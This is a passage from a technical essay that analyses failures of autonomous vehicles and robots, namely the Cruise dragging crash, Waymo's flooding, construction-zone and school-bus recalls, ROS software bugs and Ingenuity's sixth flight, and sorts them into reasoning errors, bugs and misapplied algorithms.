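Waymo's school-bus recall may be an example of the last kind. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. The wrong predictions in the Uber crash belong in the previous section, because they followed from lost positions and unsuitable goals in the world model.

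A bad outcome doesn't prove a reasoning error. A car that brakes for a child may have made the right choice even if a lorry then hits the car from behind.

### How a planner weighs actions

Many planners generate a set of candidate movements in every cycle, predict the outcome of each, and pick the one with the lowest penalty score. The score usually combines collision risk, delay, discomfort and traffic violations. Developers set the weight of each part by hand or derive it from recordings of human driving.

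Suppose a car on a fast road detects water across its lane. It can drive through slowly, or stop and call for help. The planner in this invented example calculates

cost = *Wp* + 200*r* + *t*,

where *p* is the probability that the water is too deep to cross, *r* is the probability that another vehicle hits the car from behind, and *t* is the delay in minutes. *W* is the weight that the developers gave to getting stuck or swept away.

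| | Drive through slowly | Stop before the water |
|---|---|---|
| Water too deep (*p*) | 10% | 0, because the car stays out |
| Hit from behind (*r*) | 1% | 4% |
| Delay (*t*) | 0.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cost if *W* = 100 | 10 + 2 + 0.5 = 12.5 | 0 + 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Cost if *W* = 200 | 20 + 2 + 0.5 = 22.5 | 0 + 8 + 10 = 18 |

The car drives into the water at a weight of 100 and stops at 200, with the choice changing at 155. The choice also depends on the road. On a slow street, where the risk of a rear-end collision might be 0.5% for either action, the expected penalty is 11.5 for driving on and 11 for stopping. With the original weight of 100, the car would therefore stop on the slow street but drive into equally deep water on the fast road.

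Weights only affect the choice among candidate movements that the planner has generated. If turning into a side street isn't one of them, the car won't do it, whatever the weights are. Developers can also set hard limits, for instance by rejecting every movement that would hit a person, however well it scores. Such a limit only works if the software has detected the person.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

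On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Most of the public evidence comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled the report's scattered data into one timeline. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

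The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman still objects to the acceleration, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and because extra speed leaves less time to react to surprises.

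Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths the Cruise software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. This is a wrong prediction in the sense defined above, since the software had both paths and failed to combine them. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

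About a second later, the Cruise software stopped tracking her continuously and recognised her only now and then. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. The software detected that something was in the road and sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped after 1.78 seconds and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

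Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the second movement. A collision detection subsystem determined what the car did after a crash, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. The subsystem classed this collision as a side impact and ordered a pullover. According to Koopman, it relied on the tracked positions of objects just before the impact. The car's body largely hid the woman from the lidar at that moment, so the software calculated her position incorrectly. Pulling over was the wrong response with a person under the car, though it is often reasonable because a stationary car can also be a danger.

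A second error was that the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to reach that lane. In its summary of the findings, Cruise calls this a "semantic mapping error" and a contributing factor, though not a leading cause of the movement. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* instead describes a location error. This was a fault in the world model if the map had the wrong label for the lane, or a perception error if the map was right and the car misjudged its position on it. Cruise's wording fits the first explanation better.

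The car dragged the woman at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its left front wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body resisted the movement. The software registered the wheel slip and at 5.8 seconds switched to a degraded mode, which brought the car to a halt at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise, the pullover could have continued for up to 30 metres. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

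Perception errors, including the lost track, contributed to the dragging. The strongest reason to count it as a reasoning error as well is that the car braked because its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user, then drove on two seconds later without establishing what the obstacle was. Its information was too poor to locate the woman but sufficient to justify staying still. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without checking.

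### Where Koopman and the commissioned report differ

Cruise writes that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman, and CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Exponent also names the failure to anticipate her movement into the lane as a contributing factor.

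Much of this dispute is about what to compare the car with. Few human drivers can start braking within 0.78 seconds, so the first impact was close to unavoidable by a human standard. A computer can react faster, and the industry often cites quick reactions as an advantage of automated cars. Koopman criticises the analysis for comparing the car with a highly capable robot in some places and with a human driver in others. His objection is fair, but it matters less for the dragging than for the first impact.

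The accounts also differ on where the woman was. In its recall filing, Cruise writes that the Nissan propelled her onto the ground in front of the car, and gives a pedestrian "low on the ground" as an example of when the defect could occur. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. A remote operator had seen her there on video. If he is right, the defect may not be limited to people already lying on the road.

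Exponent focused on the wrong classification of the impact, while Koopman considers it poor design for a car that has hit something unidentified to move at all before a remote operator has assessed the scene. Keeping the car stopped until then works even when the classification is wrong, but cars would sometimes block traffic after trivial bumps. Koopman had no data of his own, and parts of the analysis he relied on are redacted.

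Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as evidence of a performance insufficiency. Cruise nevertheless recalled the software on 950 units and said the updated version would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate would mean about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had reached by June 2026. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025. Cruise had ceased operations by then, so there is little evidence from the road about how well the repair worked.

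### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), the storm swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

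Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles in May. It describes the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways", where a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The recall filing gives no cause. A planner like the invented one above would behave this way because stopping on a fast road carries a greater risk of a rear-end collision, but other designs could do the same.

From the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim measure did not change how the cars weighed water against other risks. It reduces the number of dangerous choices the software has to make, but only if the controls identify the flood in time. In May, another Waymo car got stranded in Atlanta after a downpour. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis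 get stuck* (2026) places this event after a software update for flooding, whereas Waymo's filing mentions only the restrictions and a final remedy still in development.

Waymo later changed the software too. Before it resumed service in San Antonio in September, it improved floodwater detection, heavy rain alerts and how the cars adjust their routes. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to all riders in the city in October. Better detection alone might not have helped in April, because the car had already detected the water. The new software would help if it also judges more accurately whether a car can get through.

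On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended its service there. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded street. If the software stopped the first car on purpose, it may have made the opposite choice from the one in April and still left the car blocking the intersection. But the water may have disabled the car, and it is unclear from the news reports which happened.

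### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's June 2026 recall covers failures that arose in at least two ways. The company's first filing with NHTSA lists 13 events. In the six in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Maps or route data that lacked the closures may also have contributed.

The other seven events all happened in the Bay Area on 18 May. Each car drove between cones into a freeway lane with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The filing doesn't name the other hazards. Suppose a piece of tyre lay in the lane ahead and cones closed the lane beside it. A car could enter the closed lane because it did not recognise the closure, which would be a perception or world-model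 fault. It would be a reasoning error if the car recognised the closure but made the same movement because its planner gave more weight to avoiding the tyre than to staying out of a zone with workers in it.

The two faults can also combine. If the recogniser gives a real construction zone a probability of only 30%, the planner counts only 30% of the harm of entering it, and a weight that is slightly too low may be enough to send the car through the cones. "And/or" could therefore accurately describe a single event as well as cover several different ones.

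Waymo's repair addressed both possible faults. According to the amended filing that NHTSA published in July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority, and slows the car when it may already be inside one, which helps whichever fault let it in. All driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June, and Waymo announced the return of public freeway rides on 30 July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

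The problem continued after the repair. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises a later recall filing, lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department cited three cars that had entered a closed section near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco.

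Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November. The recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had no final remedy by the end of November. It reports no collisions or injuries from these events. The number of incidents doesn't give a failure rate without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, but the new incidents show that the June changes to recognition and ranking were not enough.

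### Language models as planners

Some robots use a language model to plan. The software gives the model an instruction, a description or image of the scene, and a list of skills such as "pick up" and "open". The model returns a sequence of skills, and other programs carry them out.

Suppose somebody asks a one-armed robot to put a pan into a closed cupboard. The plan "pick up the pan, open the cupboard, put the pan inside" fails at the second step, because the robot's only hand is holding the pan. The plan "pick up the pan, put it inside" also fails, but perhaps because the model misidentified the cupboard as open. Engineers can tell the two errors apart by giving the model a correct written description of the scene. If the plan is still wrong, the model has made a reasoning error.

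The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, described in the first section, come close to this test. Even when given the exact state of every object, their strongest agent failed 55% of the hard tasks in simulation.

These failures can't all be attributed to reasoning, especially at steps that need precision, where exact states hardly helped. A program can choose the right action and still move a part a millimetre too far, and it can't work out an object's friction from its position. The 55% is therefore an upper limit on failures from bad choices in those runs, and the true share may be much smaller.

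The reasons a language model writes for its plan may not describe the calculation that produced the plan, so having them does not necessarily make the model easier to diagnose than other planners. If the stated reason for a route is that the floor was wet, a better test is to describe the floor as dry and see whether the route changes.

### Was the information missing, or did the software misuse it?

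It is unclear whether the failure on the flooded road in San Antonio was a reasoning error. The software detected the water and the car still drove in, which suggests that it used the right information badly. But the software had judged the water only "potentially" untraversable. If it estimated a 10% chance that the water was too deep, it lacked the most important fact, that the water was far too deep, and slowing down may have been a defensible response to the information it had.

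In the invented planner, the software multiplies the probability *p* by the weight *W*, so doubling either one makes the car stop. An engineer who sees only a car in the water therefore cannot tell whether the probability estimate or the weight was too low.

The log would help, because it could include the estimate at the moment of the choice. If the software put the probability at 90%, the fault was almost certainly in the choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the invented planner would then drive in only if *W* were below about 17. If the logged estimate was 10%, engineers can replay the event with the true value, 100%. The planner would then stop, so correct information would have prevented the failure. This doesn't prove that the estimate was poor, since nobody can expect certainty from a camera image of muddy water.

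To judge the estimate, engineers would have to collect all the cases where the software estimated a probability of about 10%. If the water was too deep in 40% of them, the software systematically underestimated the danger, and the fault lies in perception or the world model. If it was too deep in about 10%, the estimate was well calibrated. A better sensor might still have improved the estimate, but given the information the software had, any remaining fault lies in the weight or in the candidates the planner considered.

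Whether the weight is wrong depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined from logs. Somebody has to decide whether fewer rear-end collisions and shorter delays justify driving into dangerous water once in ten such encounters. Waymo evidently decided that its software's behaviour was unacceptable, because it classed the behaviour as a defect. It has not published the estimates or the weights, so outsiders can't tell which were wrong.

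Failures are also hard to classify when information is somewhere in the machine but doesn't reach the module that chooses the action. The Cruise car's camera images showed the woman's legs, but no tracked person reached the subsystem that ordered the pullover. It seems best to call a failure a reasoning error only if the information reached the module that chose the action. By that rule, the camera images don't make the pullover a reasoning error. The presumption that the obstacle might be a person would, if the subsystem received it, but the public accounts don't establish whether it did. If it didn't, the fault lay in how the modules passed on information, which is closer to the discarded history in the Uber crash.

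The same question arises in the second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May 2026 at a hand signal from a police officer directing traffic. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. If the software dropped the order to stop when it lost sight of the officer, the world model had discarded necessary information. If the world model kept the order but the planner gave more weight to the apparently clear junction, the planner made a reasoning error. A log of the world model at the moment the car moved off would show which fault occurred.

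## Software bugs

Some failures result from programming mistakes rather than bad estimates or wrong priorities. A software bug is code that violates its specification or does not do what its programmers intended. Configuration files count as code here because people write them and the machine follows them.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example of a bug from open-source driving software. The program received signals from two sources, the car's own perception and an external one, and compared the times of their messages. If the perception message was too old, the program should have discarded the perception signals, but it discarded the external signals instead. The programmers' intention is clear because the condition just above the wrong line tests the age of the perception message. The repair changed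 a single variable name.

Under the strict definition of a bug, "intended" refers to what the programmers meant a piece of code to compute. If the code computes exactly that and the machine still fails, the fault lies in the design or the training. The one-second suppression of emergency braking in Uber's test car was therefore not a bug, because engineers had put it there on purpose. A looser reading of "intended" would make every failure a bug. For example, developers want a pedestrian detector to find every pedestrian, so each missed pedestrian would count as a bug, and the word would no longer help anyone find the cause.

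### Why a trained network can fail without a faulty line

Suppose a detector with 50 million weights misses people in dark coats. Its code does the arithmetic correctly, and its weights are the ones training produced. No document specifies what any single weight should be, so engineers have nothing to compare it with. They also can't just adjust a few weights to raise the score for a person in a dark coat, because the same weights affect the scores for bins, shop windows and other people. They usually have to collect more examples and retrain the detector, which changes most of the weights and can cause errors in cases it used to get right.

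Bugs can also occur in the code around a network. A script may swap the labels "pedestrian" and "cyclist" in part of the training data, or the car's software may send pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network trained on values from 0 to 1. Both errors come from a faulty line of code, but from the outside they look like poor training. Engineers can run the same image through the network in the car and in the training environment. If only the car gives a wrong answer, the bug is probably in the car's code. This test won't reveal the swapped labels, because they affect the network's answers in both places.

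### How a bug reaches the motors

Many of the documented examples come from the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, control a robot by exchanging messages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects bugs that arise between nodes, or between nodes and the robot's hardware or surroundings. The examples from that study are real, but the ones with round numbers below are invented.

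**Units and coordinate frames.** If a planner requests a turn of 30 degrees per second and the motor controller interprets the number as radians per second, the command is 57 times too large, and the motors turn as fast as their limits allow. A wrong sign can be just as bad. In one ROS controller, the software that calculates movement from the wheels reported the turning speed in the opposite direction. A steering program that relied on this value alone would mistake a drift to the left for one to the right and steer further left, making the drift worse.

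**Numeric overflow.** Computers often store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit counter goes up to 2,147,483,647 and then jumps to −2,147,483,648. If a delivery robot counts 4,096 steps per wheel turn and moves 0.4 metres each turn, the counter overflows after about 210 kilometres without a restart. Software that converts the count to metres before calculating speed then registers a backward jump of 420 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A speed controller without a plausibility check would respond with full forward power.

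A robot can keep moving after its software fails, because a motor controller often carries out its last command until a new one arrives. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe a navigation program that got stuck at its last speed command after an unhandled error, so the robot kept moving. In another case, a user's request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot drove on even after it had hit an obstacle.

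**Missed deadlines.** A machine can fail because a correct command comes too late. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels an extra 60 centimetres if its braking command is 0.4 seconds late. The delay may occur because an unrelated program is using the processor. In one bug in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a node registered and removed itself in an endless loop, which used a great deal of computing time. In another, a robot did not recalculate its path once a second as it should have, and it hesitated for a long time in front of a new obstacle.

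Configuration errors can cut off or distort the data a program needs. ROS nodes find each other's messages by name. If a lidar program publishes its data as "laser_scan" and the mapping program reads from "scan", both run normally, but the map receives no data. One camera program used calibration values that did not match the camera, so it represented a flat floor as a slope. In a planner for robot arms, the planning scene was missing the shapes of obstacles, so the planner could plan a path straight through them.

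**Mismatched versions.** A new model may output its scores in the order "pedestrian, cyclist, car" while the code still reads them as "car, pedestrian, cyclist". The software then labels a person as a car, with a high score, and the planner predicts that the person will follow the lane. Mismatches between ordinary programs and the libraries they need are also common. *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that as many as 15% of reported ROS bugs are of this kind, and that simple tools could find many of them.

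Errors in machine-learning libraries can make a system less accurate without crashing it. An update may change how a library shrinks images, or a routine for one type of chip may return slightly wrong numbers. A self-driving car's pedestrian detector may then still output boxes with plausible scores but find fewer people, and the car doesn't brake for those it misses. To catch such an error, engineers can run a fixed set of images through the detector before and after every update and compare the outputs number by number.

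### The sixth flight of Ingenuity

On 22 May 2021, NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight on Mars. It was meant to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, take pictures along a short leg to the south, and land 50 metres to the northeast. Nobody could steer it from Earth because radio signals take too long, as Engineering News' *Nasa’s Mars helicopter had in-flight problem on its sixth mission* explains. It therefore flew autonomously, using algorithms that engineers had written by hand rather than learned ones.

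NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot Håvard Grip, describes how these algorithms worked. The software calculated position, speed and tilt from an inertial unit's readings. To keep errors from building up, a camera photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each image, the software read the time stamp, predicted where rocks and sand ripples should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the picture. It used the differences to correct its estimates, which a controller used to adjust the flight 500 times a second.

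About 54 seconds into the flight, the image delivery system lost an image. The loss hardly mattered, but all later images arrived with wrong time stamps. NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one image interval, the helicopter flew 4/30 ≈ 0.13 metres in that time.

If each image carried the time of the one before it, the software predicted the view from a point 13 centimetres further back, found the rocks in the wrong place, and treated the mismatch as an error in its estimated position. At a perfectly steady speed, one correction to that estimate would have made the later images match. But a helicopter tilts constantly to hold its course. At a height of 10 metres, tilting at 20 degrees per second moves the centre of the camera's view by about 12 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. The inertial unit registered each tilt at the right time, but the images showed it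 at the wrong time, so the two conflicted repeatedly. Each time, the software corrected its estimates, the controller tilted the helicopter in response, and the new tilt caused another conflict.

This reconstruction is simplified, but it fits NASA's description of software that constantly corrected for "phantom errors". Each correction was reasonable given the time stamp, and nothing indicated that the time stamps were wrong. Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees, with spikes in power consumption.

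The helicopter still landed within about 5 metres of the target. Its designers had given the control system a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including errors in timing, before the swings grew out of control. The rotors, their actuators and the power supply also had enough spare capacity for the violent corrections. NASA had designed the software to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent, to keep the estimates smooth just before touchdown. On this flight, that also removed the source of the false corrections, so the helicopter stopped swinging and landed at the planned speed.

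NASA calls the loss of the image a "glitch" and does not trace it to a particular line of code. Hardware could have caused it. The shift in the times of all later images was very probably a bug, since nobody would design a system to respond to one lost image that way. Ingenuity's last flight, in 2024, failed for a different reason, which the next section covers.

### What researchers found in real code

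Most public counts of robot bugs come from open-source projects, where researchers can read the code, the repairs and the developers' discussions. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 saved code changes in two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. It identified 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of affected component. Later research on driving software has built on this classification.

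Researchers collected 221 bugs from seven robot systems built on ROS, including research robots, industrial arms and drone software. They recreated the faulty versions so that others could run them, and gave each bug one or more labels. General programming mistakes, such as wrong logic or a typing error, occurred in 123 bugs (56%). Problems with building, installing or combining programs occurred in 77 (35%), wrong settings in 28 (13%), and mistakes in coordinating simultaneous processes in 20 (9%). Wrong descriptions of the robot or its world, such as those using the wrong units, also occurred in 20. In 54 cases (24%), the visible failure was that the software could not be built or installed, which hinders developers but can't make a robot move. In 68 cases (31%), the program kept running but did the wrong thing.

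Chen, Huai and colleagues studied a larger and more recent sample of 1,331 bug repairs made to the driving software Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023. Two people who had contributed to both projects labelled each repair. A flawed algorithm was the root cause in about two thirds of cases. The most common repairs improved path planning (23%), followed by those that corrected how data flowed through the software (14%). Problems with stopping and parking stood out among the symptoms, accounting for 178 of the 2,473 recorded. There were more symptoms than repairs because one bug can have several symptoms.

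The sample behind these shares has two limitations. Many repairs in the path-planning group refined how the car changes lanes or avoids obstacles. Some of the original code may have done what its programmers intended, but not well enough, which would not count as a bug under the strict definition. The researchers also excluded every repair that changed more than one file. In the collection of 221 ROS bugs, 36% of the repairs changed at least two files, so this restriction probably removed many bugs, especially those that involve several modules.

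Chen, Chen and colleagues found 364 interaction bugs in ten ROS projects and examined a random third of them, 121 in all. Of these, 83 (69%) involved communication between programs, 18 (15%) concerned the hardware, and 20 (17%) concerned the robot's response to its surroundings, most often faulty collision detection. The largest single group was 23 bugs in which developers had set up programs' connections or names wrongly.

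The effect on the robot could be determined for 86 bugs. The largest group, 27, crashed the software. Eleven kept the robot from starting a task, eight made it do something other than what the user had ordered, and seven kept it from stopping properly. Four produced paths that led directly through obstacles. Bugs that cause dangerous movement are therefore a minority in this sample, although a crash can also be dangerous if the robot is moving at the time.

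*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises research by Tang and colleagues on 235 bugs in openpilot, driver-assistance software that works with many existing car models. The largest group (31%) concerned the interface with particular cars, while 26% concerned planning and control.

The share of each type of bug depends heavily on what researchers collect and how they label it. Fixes to how simultaneous processes coordinate made up 0.3% of the sample from Apollo and Autoware, but such mistakes occurred in 9% of the 221 ROS bugs, so neither number is a general rate for robot software. The counts also don't show how often bugs cause harm, because a bug that stops a program from installing counts as much as one that drives an arm into a person. Commercial fleets may also have different bugs.

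### Which bugs tests and simulations miss

Developers often repair a bug without writing a test for it. Of the 221 ROS bugs, developers repaired 156 that caused a failure when the software started or ran. Only 15 of those repairs came with an automated test that could catch the bug if it returned.

When tests do exist, they can detect only the failures they were written to find. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of varied inputs to software. Most fuzzers for ROS check for crashes, memory errors and conflicts between simultaneous processes. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, they would miss a robot that rejects every task without crashing. Developers can add rules such as "the robot must stop in front of an obstacle", but must write each one by hand.

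Driving simulators make this easier because a collision is a clear failure whatever caused it. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a fuzzer that varied traffic scenes in a simulator and checked how the car drove. It found 34 bugs, with 18 in Autoware, 13 in another driving program and three in the simulator itself. The collision check helped detect 76% of the bugs, and 60% triggered checks for traffic violations. A bug that only makes the car pass a cyclist too closely would trigger neither kind of check unless the developers had defined a minimum distance.

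Simulation also can't reveal bugs in the parts it replaces. A simulator that delivers every image with the right time stamp would not have produced Ingenuity's problem, and one with a generic car would miss most of openpilot's faulty interfaces. Tests of individual programs can also miss bugs, because each program may work correctly with the messages its developers expect but fail with the ones other programs send.

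Rare timing conflicts are hard to find even with the right equipment. In one ROS program, a new map made the software delete the old one from memory. If a laser scan arrived at the wrong moment, another part of the program tried to read the deleted map and crashed. Suppose this happens at one in 10,000 map updates and the robot receives one update a minute. A one-hour test has about a 0.6% chance of triggering the crash, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would have one crash every ten minutes on average.

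### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed down for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. In one of them, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

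According to Waymo's December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, its cars had long been programmed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September, linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, and reported no collisions.

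The filing does not establish that this was a bug, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. A programmer may have made a mistake in the new prediction method. If the method was a trained model, it may have worked as trained and still predicted badly around stopped school buses, which would be a performance insufficiency. Or the predictions may have been acceptable, but the planner ranked clearing the path above standing still, which would be a reasoning error. The behaviour appeared with one release, but this doesn't settle the cause, because an update can introduce a bad model or a bad priority as easily as a coding mistake.

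The repair suggests that the software ranked its priorities wrongly. According to Waymo, the repaired software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of standing still for a school bus. But this change would also have hidden a bug in the predictions, much as a planner that always waits would. To tell which was at fault, engineers would have to compare the new method's specification with its output during one of these encounters. Whatever the cause, replaying recorded school-bus stops with the August software before its release might well have revealed the problem.

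A "software recall" isn't necessarily caused by a bug. It means that the manufacturer or the regulator has found a safety defect that needs a remedy, and the defect can be a bug, a poorly trained model or an unwise rule. The cars don't necessarily go back to a workshop either. Waymo owns all 3,067 affected systems and had finished updating them by 17 November, having started on 5 November, before its safety board decided on the recall on 2 December. The recall filing lists the share of systems with the defect as 100%, because every car runs a copy of the same code. A recall for badly made brake hoses may include cars without the defect.

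The update did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district recorded five in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports totals of 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

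In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

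A majority of incidents after the repair does not show that the repair achieved nothing, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the two months before the update was complete and 60 in the twelve months after it. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 5. If all 60 happened by March, in about four months, the rate would have fallen only to 15. The quoted finding does not give the exact share, and a proper comparison would also need the number of school buses the cars encountered in each period. Even a lower rate would not show that the remedy was adequate, since the cars kept doing what the recall was meant to stop.

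The later incidents may also have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the first of six Atlanta cases to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo gave a different explanation for the case that prompted NHTSA's original investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes the company as saying that the car approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign "were not visible". If so, the fault lay in perception, or in a world model that did not assume a stopped school bus might be unloading children, and correctly fixing the priority rule would not have prevented the incident. NHTSA has asked both whether the remedy worked and what caused the incidents that came after it.

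## Algorithms applied to tasks they were not trained for

An algorithm can run without bugs, do exactly what its developers built it to do, and still be wrong for the job. A misapplied algorithm is one that somebody uses on a task whose inputs, machine, goals or tolerated error differ from those its developers trained or designed it for. There are five kinds of mismatch:

- Inputs: the data differ from the training data, as when a recogniser trained on summer photographs meets winter streets. Engineers call this distribution shift.
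- Body and sensors: the software moves to a machine with a longer arm, a different camera position or weaker brakes.
- Goal: the algorithm optimises something other than what the new task requires.
- Tolerated error: the old task could absorb the algorithm's mistakes, and the new one can't.
- Operating conditions: the machine works faster, for longer or with less supervision than its developers assumed.

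The mismatches often occur together. A higher camera position, for example, is a change of sensors that also changes the images. But an algorithm can fail on inputs that are entirely familiar. Suppose a warehouse robot detects obstacles reliably from 2 metres away. A formula that Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, applies to such robots adds the distance covered before braking starts, the braking distance and a margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs

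1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

If the owner doubles the robot's speed, it needs 2.6 metres to stop. The camera still captures the same aisles and pallets, and the detector finds as many of them as before, but the robot may not stop in time. More training images from the warehouse would help only if they extended the detector's range.

A wrong goal can be just as hard to find in the data. A navigation program that learned to minimise travel time and collisions among shelves may pass hospital patients at a distance of 20 centimetres, even if it recognises every patient correctly, because nothing in its training penalised passing that close.

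### How much error can a change of inputs cause?

The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to a model *h* that answers yes or no, such as "is there a person in this image?". If ε(*h*) is the model's error rate on the old task and ε′(*h*) its error rate on the new one, then

ε′(*h*) ≤ ε(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

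A model's error on the new task is at most the sum of its error on the old task, half the divergence between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the single model that does best across both tasks.

The divergence *d* depends on the kind of model used. Any two models of that kind disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½*d*. A change of colour therefore adds nothing to the divergence if the models receive only greyscale images. The best joint model has the lowest sum of errors on the two tasks, and λ is that sum.

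Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 2% of summer images, ½*d* is 10 percentage points, and the best joint model is wrong on 1% of summer images and 2% of winter images. The bound for winter is then 2 + 10 + 3 = 15%. The reasoning behind it takes three steps:

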